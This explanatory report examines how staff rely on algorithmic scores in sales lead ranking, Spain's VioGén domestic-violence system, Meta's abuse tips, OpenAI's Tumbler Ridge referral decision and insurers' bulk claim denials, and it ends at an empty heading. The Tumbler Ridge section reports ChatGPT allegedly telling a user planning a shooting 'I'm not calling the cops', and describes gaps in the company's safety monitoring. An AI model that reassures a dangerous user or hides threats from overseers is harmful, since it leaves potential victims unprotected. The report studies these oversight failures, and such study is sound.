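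Whether freedom to disagree with the software helps depends on what information staff have that the software lacks. Allegheny's screeners used this freedom to investigate families with misleadingly low scores, but the Copenhagen dispatchers used it to disregard 22 correct alerts, so it can't explain the successes by itself.

Group discussion may have encouraged Colorado's social workers to consult the score and question it. Grimon and Mills found hints that larger teams benefited more, but the differences in harm were too uncertain to count as evidence, and the trial didn't randomize team size. No one worked alone, so the trial can't show whether an individual with the same score would have done worse than a team.

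The heating company could borrow the Colorado design by building a score from its own records, such as the boiler's age, earlier faults and missed safety checks, and leaving the new message to the clerk. The score would give the clerk information that isn't in the message, and the clerk could notice the headaches, which the score doesn't cover. To test whether this helps, the company could show clerks the score for a random half of households and later telephone a sample of customers from both halves whose messages went to sales. Counting how often clerks agreed with the score would not show whether it helped.

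## Company studies of sales-lead scoring

A sales department learns within weeks or months whether a lead bought something, but that outcome depends on the salespeople's choices as well as the customer's interest, because people seldom buy from a company that never calls them back. A model trained on sales records reflects both. This makes a lead score harder to check than it first seems in comparison with a prediction about a child's safety.

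### How past sales become a score

González-Flores and colleagues followed the usual steps to build a model for the design-software firm with the hand-made points table. They took 23,154 lead records from the firm's customer database and kept the 16,600 that contained enough information. Each had 22 fields, such as where the lead came from, which product it concerned and how often the person had responded. One field was the target, the outcome to predict. They set aside a random 30% of the records for testing, compared fifteen algorithms on the rest and chose gradient boosting. This method builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The model gives every new lead a probability.

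Newer systems also use what customers say. *SalesLoop* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system at a Chinese maker of electric and hybrid cars that combines 47 fields with transcripts of sales conversations. It predicts whether a customer will commit to buying within 30 days, as about 1.5% do. Each day, only the 10,000 highest-ranked leads go to salespeople for prompt attention. A model can therefore estimate probabilities well on average and still be useless to the sales team if it ranks the real buyers between 11,000th and 20,000th.

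### How a score can confirm itself

*To Avoid Wasting Money on Artificial Intelligence* (Eric Siegel and Michael Albert, INFORMS, 2023) describes a software company's model for scoring sales leads. Of the 10% of leads that the model scored highest, 25% bought within three months, compared with 5% of all leads. But the salespeople had always given more attention to leads they considered promising, so the model may only have learned which leads those were. The sales manager still used it. Siegel and Albert contrast this case with a mailing campaign, in which everyone on the list gets the same brochure, so differences in attention can't explain who buys.

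To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the heating company receives 500 sales leads a year from homeowners and 500 from landlords, and has time to call half of them. Landlords are the better prospects, but the sales team prefers homeowners.

| | Homeowners | Landlords |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of buying if called | 10% | 15% |
| Chance of buying if not called | 1% | 1% |
| First year: leads called | 400 | 100 |
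| First year: sales | 41 (8.2%) | 19 (3.8%) |
| Second year: leads called | 500 | 0 |
| Second year: sales | 50 (10%) | 5 (1%) |

After the first year, the company trains a model on its records. The model scores homeowners at 8.2% and landlords at 3.8%, so in the second year the team calls every homeowner and no landlords. Total sales fall from 60 to 55, whereas calling the landlords instead would have brought in 80. But homeowners look ten times as likely to buy as landlords in the new records, compared with about twice as likely in the old ones, so a manager would conclude that the score had been right and had become better at separating good leads from bad.

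This is a version of the selective labels problem. It is harder to notice here because landlords who were never called are recorded as "no sale", just like those who heard an offer and refused.

Zhang recognises that sales records mix interest with effort, and warns that a model can do better in tests by favouring people who are easy to follow up over people who need more work but are keener to buy. The carmaker retrains its model every month on the results of its own rankings, using the reward

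R = y × 1/log₂(r + 1) × (1 − τ/30),

where y is 1 if the customer bought and 0 if not, r is the lead's rank and τ is the number of days before the purchase. A purchase after 15 days is worth 0.5 if the lead was ranked first and about 0.05 if it was ranked 1,000th. A lead that doesn't buy is worth nothing, whether the customer lost interest or nobody called. Retraining of this kind helps a model keep up with a changing market, but it doesn't break the loop, because it gives most credit for sales among leads that the model already ranked highly.

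To break the loop, the company has to call some low-scored leads at random. If the heating company called 50 randomly chosen landlords in the third year, it could expect seven or eight sales, while the retrained model would predict less than one. Zhang leaves such exploration to future work, and Siegel and Albert think sales teams will rarely agree to it.

The carmaker ran a 160-day randomised trial in which 140 salespeople worked from the retrained model and 140 from a fixed version. Those using the retrained model made 4.7% more sales in one province (p = 0.047) and 8.7% more in the other (p = 0.002). This is reasonable evidence for retraining, but everyone worked from a score, so the trial didn't test whether either model selected leads better than salespeople would have on their own.

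Another of the paper's comparisons is less convincing. Of the leads that the original model ranked highly but salespeople had not marked as likely to buy, 4.66% bought within 14 days, compared with 2.05% of those the salespeople had marked. The salespeople may have overlooked good leads, but those leads also got prompt attention because of their ranking, so the comparison mixes the buyers' interest with the salespeople's effort, a problem Zhang warns about.

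### What 98.4% accuracy leaves out

The best model in the design-software study classified 98.4% of leads correctly. A program that rejected every lead would have scored 88.2%, because about 118 leads in 1,000 belonged to the category the model was meant to identify. The model did much better than that, missing about 5 of those 118 and wrongly including about 11 others.

However, that category was "qualified opportunity", a stage on the way to a sale. The study's data summary implies that about 11.8% of leads were qualified but only 0.9% ended in a sale. Even if every buyer had first been qualified, a salesperson with a perfect list of qualified leads would sell to about one in 13. *Rethinking Sales Lead Scoring with LLM-based Hierarchical Preference Ranking* (2026) criticises earlier methods for learning only from final outcomes and ignoring the stages in between. Those stages supply many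 more examples than sales do, but whether a lead reaches them depends partly on staff judgement.

The model's inputs may also have included that judgement. Its most important predictors included "reason for status" and the lead's existing classification. If staff filled in these fields after speaking to the customer, the model's predictions were partly based on their conclusion, and it would do worse on new leads that staff hadn't yet contacted. A stricter test would use only the information available when the lead arrived.

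It would also use later leads. A random split puts leads from the same month in both the training and the test data, so the test doesn't resemble predicting next year's customers. According to Zhang, promotions around Chinese New Year alone can change the carmaker's number of leads by 40–60% and bring in more people who are just browsing.

González-Flores and colleagues conclude that their model is substantially better than the firm's points table, but they compared it with fourteen other algorithms, not with the table. They also didn't measure whether the model increased sales. The firm's sales take about three months to close, and the firm had only just connected the model to its customer database. The study shows that the model could reproduce a status in old records, but not whether salespeople followed the scores or should have followed them.

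### An algorithm that did not clearly beat the managers

Ahola and Luoma (2026), in *On the difficulty of using algorithms to replace managers in decision making*, used data from a large industrial company's customer prioritisation programme to estimate what would have happened if an algorithm had chosen the priority customers instead of the managers. The algorithm worked well technically, but its choices were not clearly better than the managers'.

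Ahola and Luoma attribute this partly to the managers already choosing effectively. They argue that the benefit of an algorithm also depends on what a company can do for its priority customers and on the makeup of its customer base. If the heating company can only offer priority customers a call an hour sooner, a better ranking won't achieve much. If two housing associations provide most of its income, its staff already know whom to call first.

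The study gives reason to question the assumption that a salesperson who ignores an algorithm is losing money. But the comparison is an estimate from records that the managers' own decisions had shaped, not a trial result. The study also covers only customer ranking at one company, and managers may know much less about a stranger who has just filled in a web form.

### Why salespeople ignore recommendations

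*Doubting the Machine, Trusting the Human* (2026), a conference paper from Copenhagen Business School, examines why salespeople use AI recommendations about leads so little. It combines two datasets from European and American business-to-business markets with a large experiment. Salespeople gave human recommendations more benefit of the doubt, even when these were less accurate. They trusted AI recommendations only when these were highly accurate and came with an explanation.

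Distrust of software is only part of the explanation, because salespeople also made little use of recommendations from their own marketing departments. Marketers paid most attention to content, while salespeople focused on the sales process. For example, a marketer might value a lead who has downloaded three brochures, while a salesperson wants to know whether that person returns calls. The salespeople's caution may also have been partly justified, because although the AI models predicted better than people overall, their advantage depended on the context.

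Doctors show a similar reluctance. In *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026), 372 Danish physicians judged written cases of possible urinary infection before and after seeing a test result. Some learned that the result came from an AI system, others from a dipstick, a common urine test. The two tests were equally accurate, but physicians changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI. They had presumably used dipsticks for years, so the difference may reflect familiarity as well as distrust of AI.

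Most of this research measures how often people use a tool, not how often they are wrong to reject it. Overrides can be profitable. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a field experiment at an American chain of car-parts shops, where letting people adjust the forecasts behind the stock system raised profits by 4.92% on average. The same paper summarises *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* by Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), which reports a trial at a European savings bank. Human involvement did not reduce the quality of the AI's investment advice, and it made customers more willing to take that advice.

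People have trouble judging when to override an algorithm. The same *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which participants mixed their own forecast with the algorithm's in fixed proportions, whether or not they had useful information the algorithm lacked. As a result, they followed it too closely when they had such information and not closely enough when they didn't. Telling them which facts the algorithm used reduced the problem. A salesperson who knows that the score leaves out phone calls has good reason to depart from it after learning something useful on a call, and less reason otherwise.

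In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Krakowski, Haftor and colleagues (2026) report a field experiment with sales experts at a pharmaceutical company. They tailored working procedures, decision-making authority, training and incentives to each person's way of thinking. According to the Stockholm School of Economics' *AI that fits your personality boosts sales meetings by 40 percent*, sales rose by 16% with the tailored version and fell by 20% with the standard one. This suggests that how a company introduces a tool matters. The experiment is not evidence about reliance on lead scores, because it did not vary which leads the software selected or how accurately it selected them.

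On balance, the sales evidence points more towards underreliance than the hiring experiment, in which participants largely adopted a program's bias. A likely reason is that many salespeople can choose their own leads, have information about them that the software lacks, and earn more if they choose well.

### Routing without a salesperson's choice

Salespeople can ignore a lead's score only if they see the lead. INSEAD Knowledge's *Your Best Sales Tool Isn't Your Tech Stack* describes growing pressure on business-to-business sales teams to hand work over to autonomous agents. NIM Marketing Intelligence Review's *Generative AI* describes a telemarketing experiment in which software generated the leads and human agents then tried to sell them credit cards. Under such an arrangement, the human agents never see the leads that the software drops.

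If the heating company sends every low-scored lead an automatic brochure, its salespeople can no longer override a wrong score, and the company loses a way to discover the model's errors. In the landlord example, a few salespeople who distrusted the score would have kept calling landlords, and their sales would have shown that the model was wrong. Full automation prevents those calls as well as the unprofitable overrides.

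### Valuable enquiries and urgent ones

An accurate lead score can also put a person with an urgent enquiry at the back of the queue because the enquiry is worth little commercially. None of the company studies above followed such people, so they document no cases of this harm. The examples here are hypothetical.

An addiction clinic might score callers by multiplying their chance of being admitted by the income from a stay. A man with good insurance asks about a place next month. With a 30% chance of admission and $20,000 in income, he scores $6,000. A woman without insurance has just left prison and started using heroin again. With a 2% chance and the same $20,000, she scores $400, so the clinic calls him first. But after months without opioids, her body tolerates much less of the drug, and a dose she used to take could kill her.

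Both scores may be correct. A more accurate model would put uninsured callers last even more reliably, and accuracy tests would not reveal a problem. If the woman dies, the clinic will probably record only that she did not become a patient.

A law firm that ranks enquiries by expected fee could leave a small claim until Monday even though the deadline for suing is Friday. At an insurer, software built to find sales might put a call from a policyholder with water coming through the ceiling behind a request for a quote, because the policyholder's call brings in no new premium.

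Adding points for urgency to the same score would help only some of these callers. If danger earns 100 points and a lucrative contract earns 120, the contract still comes first. The software has to check for urgency separately, then rank only the non-urgent enquiries by value. The clinic may not be able to admit the woman, but someone can tell her that night where to get help.

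## Records and investigations of systems in use

Most organisations can easily calculate their agreement rate, the share of cases in which staff kept the classifier's output. A rate of 95% could mean that the software is accurate, that staff accept its output without thinking, or both.

### What 95% agreement can mean

Suppose three offices each process 1,000 cases with software that labels every case urgent or routine. In each office, staff change 50 labels, so the agreement rate is 95%.

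| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels from the software | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong labels that staff corrected | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Right labels that staff changed | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong labels after review | 0 | 70 | 230 |

Staff in Office A catch every error. Those in Office C might as well pick one label in twenty at random, and their review leaves more errors than it found. If the software is right in a share q of cases, and staff change wrong labels with probability d and right labels with probability f, the agreement rate is

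q(1 − f) + (1 − q)(1 − d).

One number can't determine three unknowns. An office could separate them by having staff judge a sample of cases without seeing the label, or by planting errors and counting how many go uncorrected. The software fault in Allegheny County amounted to an accidental test of the second kind.

An office could also compare how often staff accept the software's labels on busy and quiet days. If they accept 95% on quiet days and 99% on busy days, while the software and the mix of cases stay the same, they are checking less or are more reluctant to disagree when busy. The office would still have to find out whether the labels that staff would have changed on a quiet day were wrong.

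### VioGén

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in July 2007 to estimate whether a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again. Police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. An officer interviews the woman, consults documents and witnesses, and answers 35 questions, such as whether the man used a weapon and whether his threats have escalated in the past six months. The software weights the answers and returns one of five levels, which until 2025 ran from negligible to extreme. A woman at extreme risk gets 24-hour surveillance, while one at low risk gets little more than follow-up calls.

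Police accept the risk level that VioGén assigns about 95% of the time, according to officials cited in a 2024 New York Times investigation that The Star republished. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas, 2022) gives the same figure, taken from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) takes it from the Eticas audit. These sources therefore provide less independent support for the figure than their number suggests, and it may describe a version of the software that police no longer use.

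In one passage, Eticas writes that 95% of officers chose not to alter the score, which is different from saying that 95% of scores were left unaltered. The figure for scores could mean that every officer changes one in twenty, or that a few sceptics make all the changes. The latter would be more worrying, because a woman's protection would then depend on which officer was on duty.

The Star reports that police learn to overrule the software when the evidence warrants it, but accounts of the protocol commonly say that an officer may raise the level and not lower it. If so, an officer who thought a level was too high had to leave it alone, and the log would count this as agreement. The restriction can't explain why officers kept the lower levels, which the software gave to 83% of women in active cases, because officers were free to raise those.

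Sanz Gallardo attributes the high agreement rate to anchoring and argues that the risk level influences how police interpret the interview and the woman's account. That could happen at a follow-up assessment, when an earlier level is already on file. At the first assessment, the officer has to finish the interview before the software can produce a level, so anchoring could affect only the final judgement. Heavy caseloads are another plausible explanation. In some places, one officer is responsible for more than 100 women. Eticas cites Estévez Mendoza's suggestion that officers question the system less as their workload grows.

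### Low scores before a killing

In January 2022, Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack and that he regularly punched and kicked her. VioGén rated her risk as low. The police accepted the rating, she went home without further protection, and her husband killed her seven weeks later.

This looks like overreliance, but the published facts don't settle it. Neighbours had heard Hemid's screams and staff at her children's school had seen signs of trouble, yet they told the Times that police had not interviewed them. A police report noted that Hemid was tired and wanted to end the interview. The police have not released the assessment. The officer may have accepted a score despite answers that should have cast doubt on it, or the answers may have left out what the neighbours knew. More scepticism about the score would help in the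 first case, but in the second the police needed to gather more information before calculating it.

Another woman, Luz, received several low ratings because she was too frightened and ashamed to tell the police everything, and she knew some of the officers personally. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her rating rose to extreme and she received round-the-clock protection. An officer who had carefully compared the earlier ratings with her answers would have found nothing wrong.

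A low score can also influence a court that is supposed to act as a check on the police. In 2016, Stefany González Escarraman asked a court near Seville for a restraining order the day after VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The judge could see her swollen black eye but refused, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a judgment against the state.

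### Why 55 of 98 is not an error rate

The Times examined Spanish judicial reports published between 2010 and 2022 and found the scores of 98 women whom a partner or former partner later killed. Of these women, 55 (56%) had a rating of negligible or low. An error rate for low ratings would instead be the share of low-rated women who were later killed, which can't be calculated because the reports don't give the number of low-rated women who survived.

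A rough comparison suggests that the ratings were related to homicide. Of all women in active cases, 83% had low ratings, so if there were no relation, about 81 of the 98 women killed should have had low ratings. Dividing the deaths in each group by its share of cases gives a homicide rate nearly four times as high among women with higher ratings. The deaths span a dozen years but the caseload is from 2024, so the comparison can show only the general direction of the relationship.

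Police protection further complicates the comparison. Suppose patrols saved another 40 women with higher ratings. Without the patrols, 55 of 138 women killed would have had low ratings, or 40% rather than 56%. Saving women with higher ratings therefore raises the share of deaths among women with low ratings, which makes the system look worse.

The 98 women were also only some of the 247 whom police had assessed with VioGén, out of 990 women killed by a partner or former partner since 2007. The ministry declined to disclose all 247 scores. Sanz Gallardo restates the finding as 55 of 247, or 22%, which assumes that none of the 149 women with unpublished scores had a low rating. If all of them did, the share would be 83%. The ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that others were committed by a different partner. Both objections are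 fair, and publishing the scores and dates would show how much they matter.

Repeat violence is a better test than homicide because it is much more common and is what the software mainly predicts. According to the ministry, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm. These are error rates for the two ratings, but they exclude women who didn't go back to the police. At these rates, roughly 6,000 to 11,000 women rated at negligible or low risk in the 2024 caseload would report further violence.

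The 14%, or one woman in seven, is also a large proportion for a category called "low", and an officer who sees that word may imagine something closer to one in a hundred. Even if the estimate is accurate, the threshold or the category's name could mislead the officer who has to act on it. A police force that can't protect everyone still has to set a threshold, and in Seville about 20 new cases arrive every day.

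The ministry credits VioGén with helping to reduce repeat attacks from 40% of cases to 15% since 2007. Police training, the courts and women's willingness to report also changed over those years. Juanjo Medina, a researcher at the University of Seville who has studied the system, told the Times that its effectiveness remains unclear.

### The audit and the 2025 overhaul

Eticas, a Spanish foundation that audits algorithms, first asked the ministry for information in 2018 and got a meeting only with the help of a member of parliament. It offered to examine the system confidentially and free of charge, but the ministry never accepted. In 2021, Eticas began an external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors of domestic violence. The two foundations had no access to the code or the case data, so they used public sources and the experiences of survivors, lawyers and support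 organisations.

An audit like this can find problems that a statistical test would miss, such as women not understanding what the questions are for. But it can't measure how often the ratings are wrong, and Eticas acknowledges that its methods don't allow firm conclusions. People who helped develop VioGén or who work for the ministry or the police wrote most of the other studies of it, and they have the data but also an interest in the result.

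Spain's government announced VioGén 2 in January 2025. According to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), the software can no longer rate a woman as facing no risk, police must enter more information about her, and some women receive personal protection plans. Officials said the changes had long been planned.

Requiring more information addresses cases like Hemid's, provided that officers have time to collect it. Removing the lowest category prevents a dangerously reassuring label, but a woman who moves from "negligible" to "low" is no safer if she still gets only follow-up calls. With either change, the police still wouldn't know whether officers keep a level because they agree with it. Ujué Agudo, who found in an experiment with mock trials that people judged better before seeing a wrong AI rating, suggested to the Times that people should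 state their own decision first. If the police recorded an officer's opinion before showing the level, they would also learn how often officers agree with the levels they keep in 95% of cases.

### Reports of child abuse from Meta

Reviewers at VioGén received low scores for women who needed help. American child-abuse investigators, by contrast, say that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, sends them too many worthless reports. US law requires online platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes the reports to the police. In 2026, investigators testified in New Mexico's case against Meta that many of its tips were "junk". Meta defended its record of cooperating with law enforcement.

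The testimony shows that the tips frustrated investigators and took up their time. It doesn't provide a positive predictive value, because calculating one would require following a random sample of tips to the end. A company can answer police requests promptly while its software generates many useless tips, so Meta's cooperation and the quality of its tips have to be judged separately.

Meta has an incentive to set a low threshold for reporting suspected abuse. The cost-based threshold from decision theory is C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), where C_FP is the cost of a false positive and C_FN is the cost of a false negative. It assumes that one organisation bears both costs. A platform that knowingly fails to report abuse can face heavy fines, but the police bear most of the cost of a useless tip. If the platform counts only its own costs, C_FP is close to zero and so is the threshold. Better software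 would help, but it would not remove the incentive to report nearly everything.

Junk tips are harder to discard when no employee has looked at them. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. Under the private search doctrine, an officer may usually repeat a search that a private party has already made, as long as the officer doesn't go further. If a Meta employee opened an image before reporting it, an officer can generally open the same image without a warrant. If only software examined the image, opening it may be a new search that requires a warrant.

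American appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that software has flagged but no employee has viewed. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four e-mail attachments to images that its employees had identified as child abuse. Nobody at Google opened the copies in Wilson's e-mail. A police officer opened them without a warrant, and the Ninth Circuit ruled that this was unconstitutional. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit had accepted a similar search because the matching technique made it practically certain what the file contained. That reasoning is weaker for a classifier that judges images or messages nobody has seen before, since it can easily be wrong.

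An officer who receives an unviewed tip may therefore need a judge's permission to find out that it is worthless, and a tip with few details may not give the judge enough grounds. A brief look by a trained employee would filter out some false alarms and let the police open the rest quickly. The employee has to open each file, because approving a batch of unopened reports would not count as a private search of their contents.

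### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, most of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

In a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the decision not to refer the killer's account to the police. An automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to alert the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it, because it found no "credible and imminent planning", its standard for a referral. The user then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching people who return after a ban, but it discovered this account only after the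 police had released the killer's name.

On the first account, the classifier correctly picked out a dangerous user from among hundreds of millions, and people reviewed the case. The process failed at the handoff, though accounts differ on how. According to Mother Jones (2026), a group of employees debated whether to notify the police, and company leaders decided that the case didn't meet the standard. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports a more serious allegation. People who were at the school claim in court that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian police, and that the department responsible for public relations, under Chris Lehane, overruled them.

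Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the decision and denied that politics or public relations had played any part. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him. His denial does not settle whether investigators recommended a referral.

If the reviewers judged the case harmless under the rules, OpenAI should improve the rules or give reviewers more training. If they recommended a referral and someone above them refused, the company should change who has the final say, because better reviewers would have made no difference.

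The "imminent" standard may have been a problem no matter who applied it. It suits an emergency line, where the question is whether to send someone now, but it can miss serious cases that need action without being urgent. The attack came eight months after the ban, so a reviewer in June could have correctly concluded that nothing was about to happen.

### What the newly released conversations add

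In early December 2026, a US federal judge rejected most of OpenAI's attempt to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations sealed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). The company had argued, among other things, that a federal communications privacy law covered the accounts.

*'Barbie with a body count'* (Johnson, 2026) describes a user's conversations with ChatGPT, quoted in the newly unredacted complaints. In spring 2025, the user told ChatGPT about having and enjoying thoughts of a mass-casualty attack. In other exchanges, they mentioned access to firearms and proposed a shooting at a specific shopping mall in Edmonton. ChatGPT allegedly described the user's thinking as dangerous, but also replied, "I'm not calling the cops."

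The spring messages came before the ban, so reviewers could have seen them. Another conversation, about how the public would remember a female mass shooter, took place about six months before the attack. OpenAI had banned the first account by then, so that conversation must have come from the second. Johnson doesn't date the exchange about the mall. If it happened before June 2025, the reviewers had access to a named target and still didn't refer the case. If it happened later, no reviewer saw it, and the failure was that OpenAI didn't detect the second account.

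The replies about danger also resemble ChatGPT Health's explanations, which included a warning sign but then recommended waiting. A chatbot can accurately describe a threat without anyone at the company receiving the description. The description can protect people only if the company connects it to the system that sends cases to reviewers.

The ban may have made the user harder to monitor. OpenAI considered the case closed, but the person kept using the service under another account. An organisation that treats a ban as the end of a case needs to be good at recognising banned users who return.

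British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating and has ordered OpenAI to produce documents. The company has asked a court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Most of what is publicly known about the June decision therefore still comes from OpenAI or from people suing it.

### The new referral rule and the privacy objection

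OpenAI changed its rule before the letter to the minister. O'Leary wrote that the company had worked with mental health, behavioural and police experts "several months ago" to refine its criteria. A case can now qualify for referral even if the user never mentions the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary said that OpenAI would refer the banned account if it discovered the account today, and promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the automated thresholds. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", as DW (2026) reported.

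OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the current process. Classifiers and other software flag conversations, and trained reviewers read them in context, including earlier activity. Reviewers can dismiss a case, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. The company notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The old standard also used "imminent" and "credible", so the change depends on how flexibly investigators interpret those words.

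The company could test a new rule by giving reviewers a mixture of old cases with the outcomes hidden and counting how many they refer. This is a better test than asking whether the rule would have caught a case whose outcome everyone knows, since it is easy to say yes. The company should also reopen old cases when it loosens a rule. If the criteria changed before February, reviewing accounts banned under the stricter version might have led to a referral in time. O'Leary's letter does not mention such a review.

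The objection to a looser rule is that it exposes more innocent people to surveillance by a company and then by the state. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* describes this as a balance between privacy and public safety. People tell chatbots about violent fantasies, novels they are writing and anger they will never act on. Some may stop if they expect a police visit, including people who might have sought help because of a conversation.

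Suppose, for illustration, that ChatGPT has 300 million users and that in one year one in 100,000 of them writes something as worrying as what the reviewers saw in June 2025. That makes 3,000 accounts. If one of these users goes on to attack someone, referring them all to the police would include 2,999 people who would have hurt nobody. A local force might well have time to look into one such report, but national agencies that received thousands could end up making the same complaint as the investigators who receive Meta's tips.

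OpenAI has not said how many similar accounts it banned without a referral, so nobody outside the company can replace these numbers with real ones. The Tumbler Ridge case became known because it ended in a massacre, so it has the same limitation as the 55 low ratings in Spain. It shows that the old rule could fail terribly, but not how often the rule was wrong or how many needless referrals a better one would cause.

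A company can also take steps between banning a user and calling the police. OpenAI already notifies parents with linked accounts in rare cases of acute distress, and in April it announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact. Both are meant for users who are themselves at risk. Extending them to users who threaten others would be less intrusive than a police referral, but it would be dangerous if the person notified was a possible victim. For example, the dead at Tumbler Ridge included the killer's mother and half-brother.

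### Insurers that denied claims in bulk

Records of how long reviews took can be more informative than an agreement rate. In 2023, the American news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system at the health insurer Cigna. The software checked whether the diagnosis on a claim was among the conditions for which Cigna considered the test or procedure necessary. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor, who could reject claims in batches. According to internal documents, doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

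At 1.2 seconds per claim, one doctor could reject 300,000 claims in 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. Spending two minutes on each would have taken 10,000 hours. No one can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors were not reviewing individual cases in any ordinary sense. In Baum and Laux's terms, they were gates who provided no oversight. A 95% agreement rate could not have shown this, because careful reading could produce the same rate.

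Cigna replied that the system speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures and doesn't use artificial intelligence. It also said that the reviews take place after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. That timing limits the harm, though a patient may still receive an unexpected bill. Whether the software uses artificial intelligence makes little difference, because a fixed list can also misclassify a claim, and a doctor who approves its output without reading it won't notice.

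The 1.2-second review time doesn't show how many of the rejections were wrong. The policy may justify refusing payment when the diagnosis and procedure don't match, and in those cases the doctor's signature added nothing but did no harm. To estimate the error rate, an independent doctor would have to read a random sample of the rejected claims.

Appeals are a poor substitute for that sample. A lawsuit filed in 2023 against UnitedHealth, another American insurer, concerns nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. UnitedHealth says the software guides staff and doesn't decide what the company covers.

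Suppose there were 10,000 denials. At the alleged rates, patients would appeal 20 and win 18. Judging from the appeals alone, the number of wrongful denials could be anywhere from 18 to 9,998. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high an estimate of the share of all denials that were wrongful. But old or very ill patients may be the least able to appeal, even when their cases are strong. Whichever effect is larger, a company that relies on complaints to find its mistakes, as the heating company did with its cleared messages, will miss most of them.

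### Where each process failed

| | Output | Threshold | Reviewer | Receiving body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén | Low ratings for some women in great danger, partly from incomplete answers | "Low" included women with a 14% rate of reported further harm | Kept about 95% of levels, for unknown reasons | A judge cited the score when refusing protection |
| Meta's tips | Many useless tips, according to investigators | Low, since the police bear most of the cost | Absent for some tips | May need a warrant to open a file |
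| Tumbler Ridge | Flagged the first account; OpenAI missed the second | Too strict by OpenAI's own later standard | Found a violation; whether they recommended a referral is in dispute | Police received nothing before the attack |
| Cigna | Error rate unknown | Any mismatch could lead to a denial | An average of 1.2 seconds per claim | Patients had to appeal |

More human review would have helped least at Tumbler Ridge, where people had already read the conversations. At Cigna, a doctor was also involved but had no time to do the job. Investigators who receive Meta's tips would benefit if a person reviewed the tips before Meta sent them. Spanish police need both better information and more time to question the score.

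In the Meta case, investigators want fewer and better reports, while in the OpenAI case, the families in Tumbler Ridge wish the company had sent one more. Both companies set the threshold for reporting with little say from police, and neither can set it well without learning what became of the cases it sent. Police could tell the company the outcome of each tip, even if only by marking it "useful", "useless" or "could not open". An outside reviewer would have to read a sample of the cases a company doesn't report, because police can't comment on reports they never received.

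## What intake staff say about working with scores

If someone screening child-abuse reports sees a high score and recommends an investigation, the log records agreement. The screener may have found the score convincing, or may only have wanted to avoid questions from management. Interviews, surveys and observation can help distinguish these reasons, though people don't always know, or say, why they made a decision.

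### Allegheny County's screeners

Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018) reports two surveys of the county's hotline screeners, both conducted after the Allegheny Family Screening Tool went into use. In the second, in spring 2017, 18 of the 21 screeners replied, and 11 of them (61%) agreed that the tool was making their workplace more data-driven. If all 21 had replied, the figure would have been between 52% and 67%. This reveals little about whether screeners relied on the score, because they could consult more data without following it.

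Half the screeners were confident that the score assessed risk accurately, but thirteen (72%) said it occasionally seemed inaccurate, and another two said it seemed so a moderate amount of the time. The question asked them to compare the score with the family history in front of them, which could have exposed the software fault that was distorting scores at the time. When a score looked wrong, nine screeners told a supervisor and one contacted the technical staff, yet the fault lasted almost two more years. The scores they doubted may have had other problems, but recalculating a few by hand would have been an easy way to find out.

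*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with nine screeners and four supervisors at the hotline, and observation of most of them at work, about five years after the tool was introduced. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) combines interviews with an analysis of past decisions. The same ten researchers wrote both papers, and some remarks appear in both, so agreement between them isn't independent confirmation.

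### Workload

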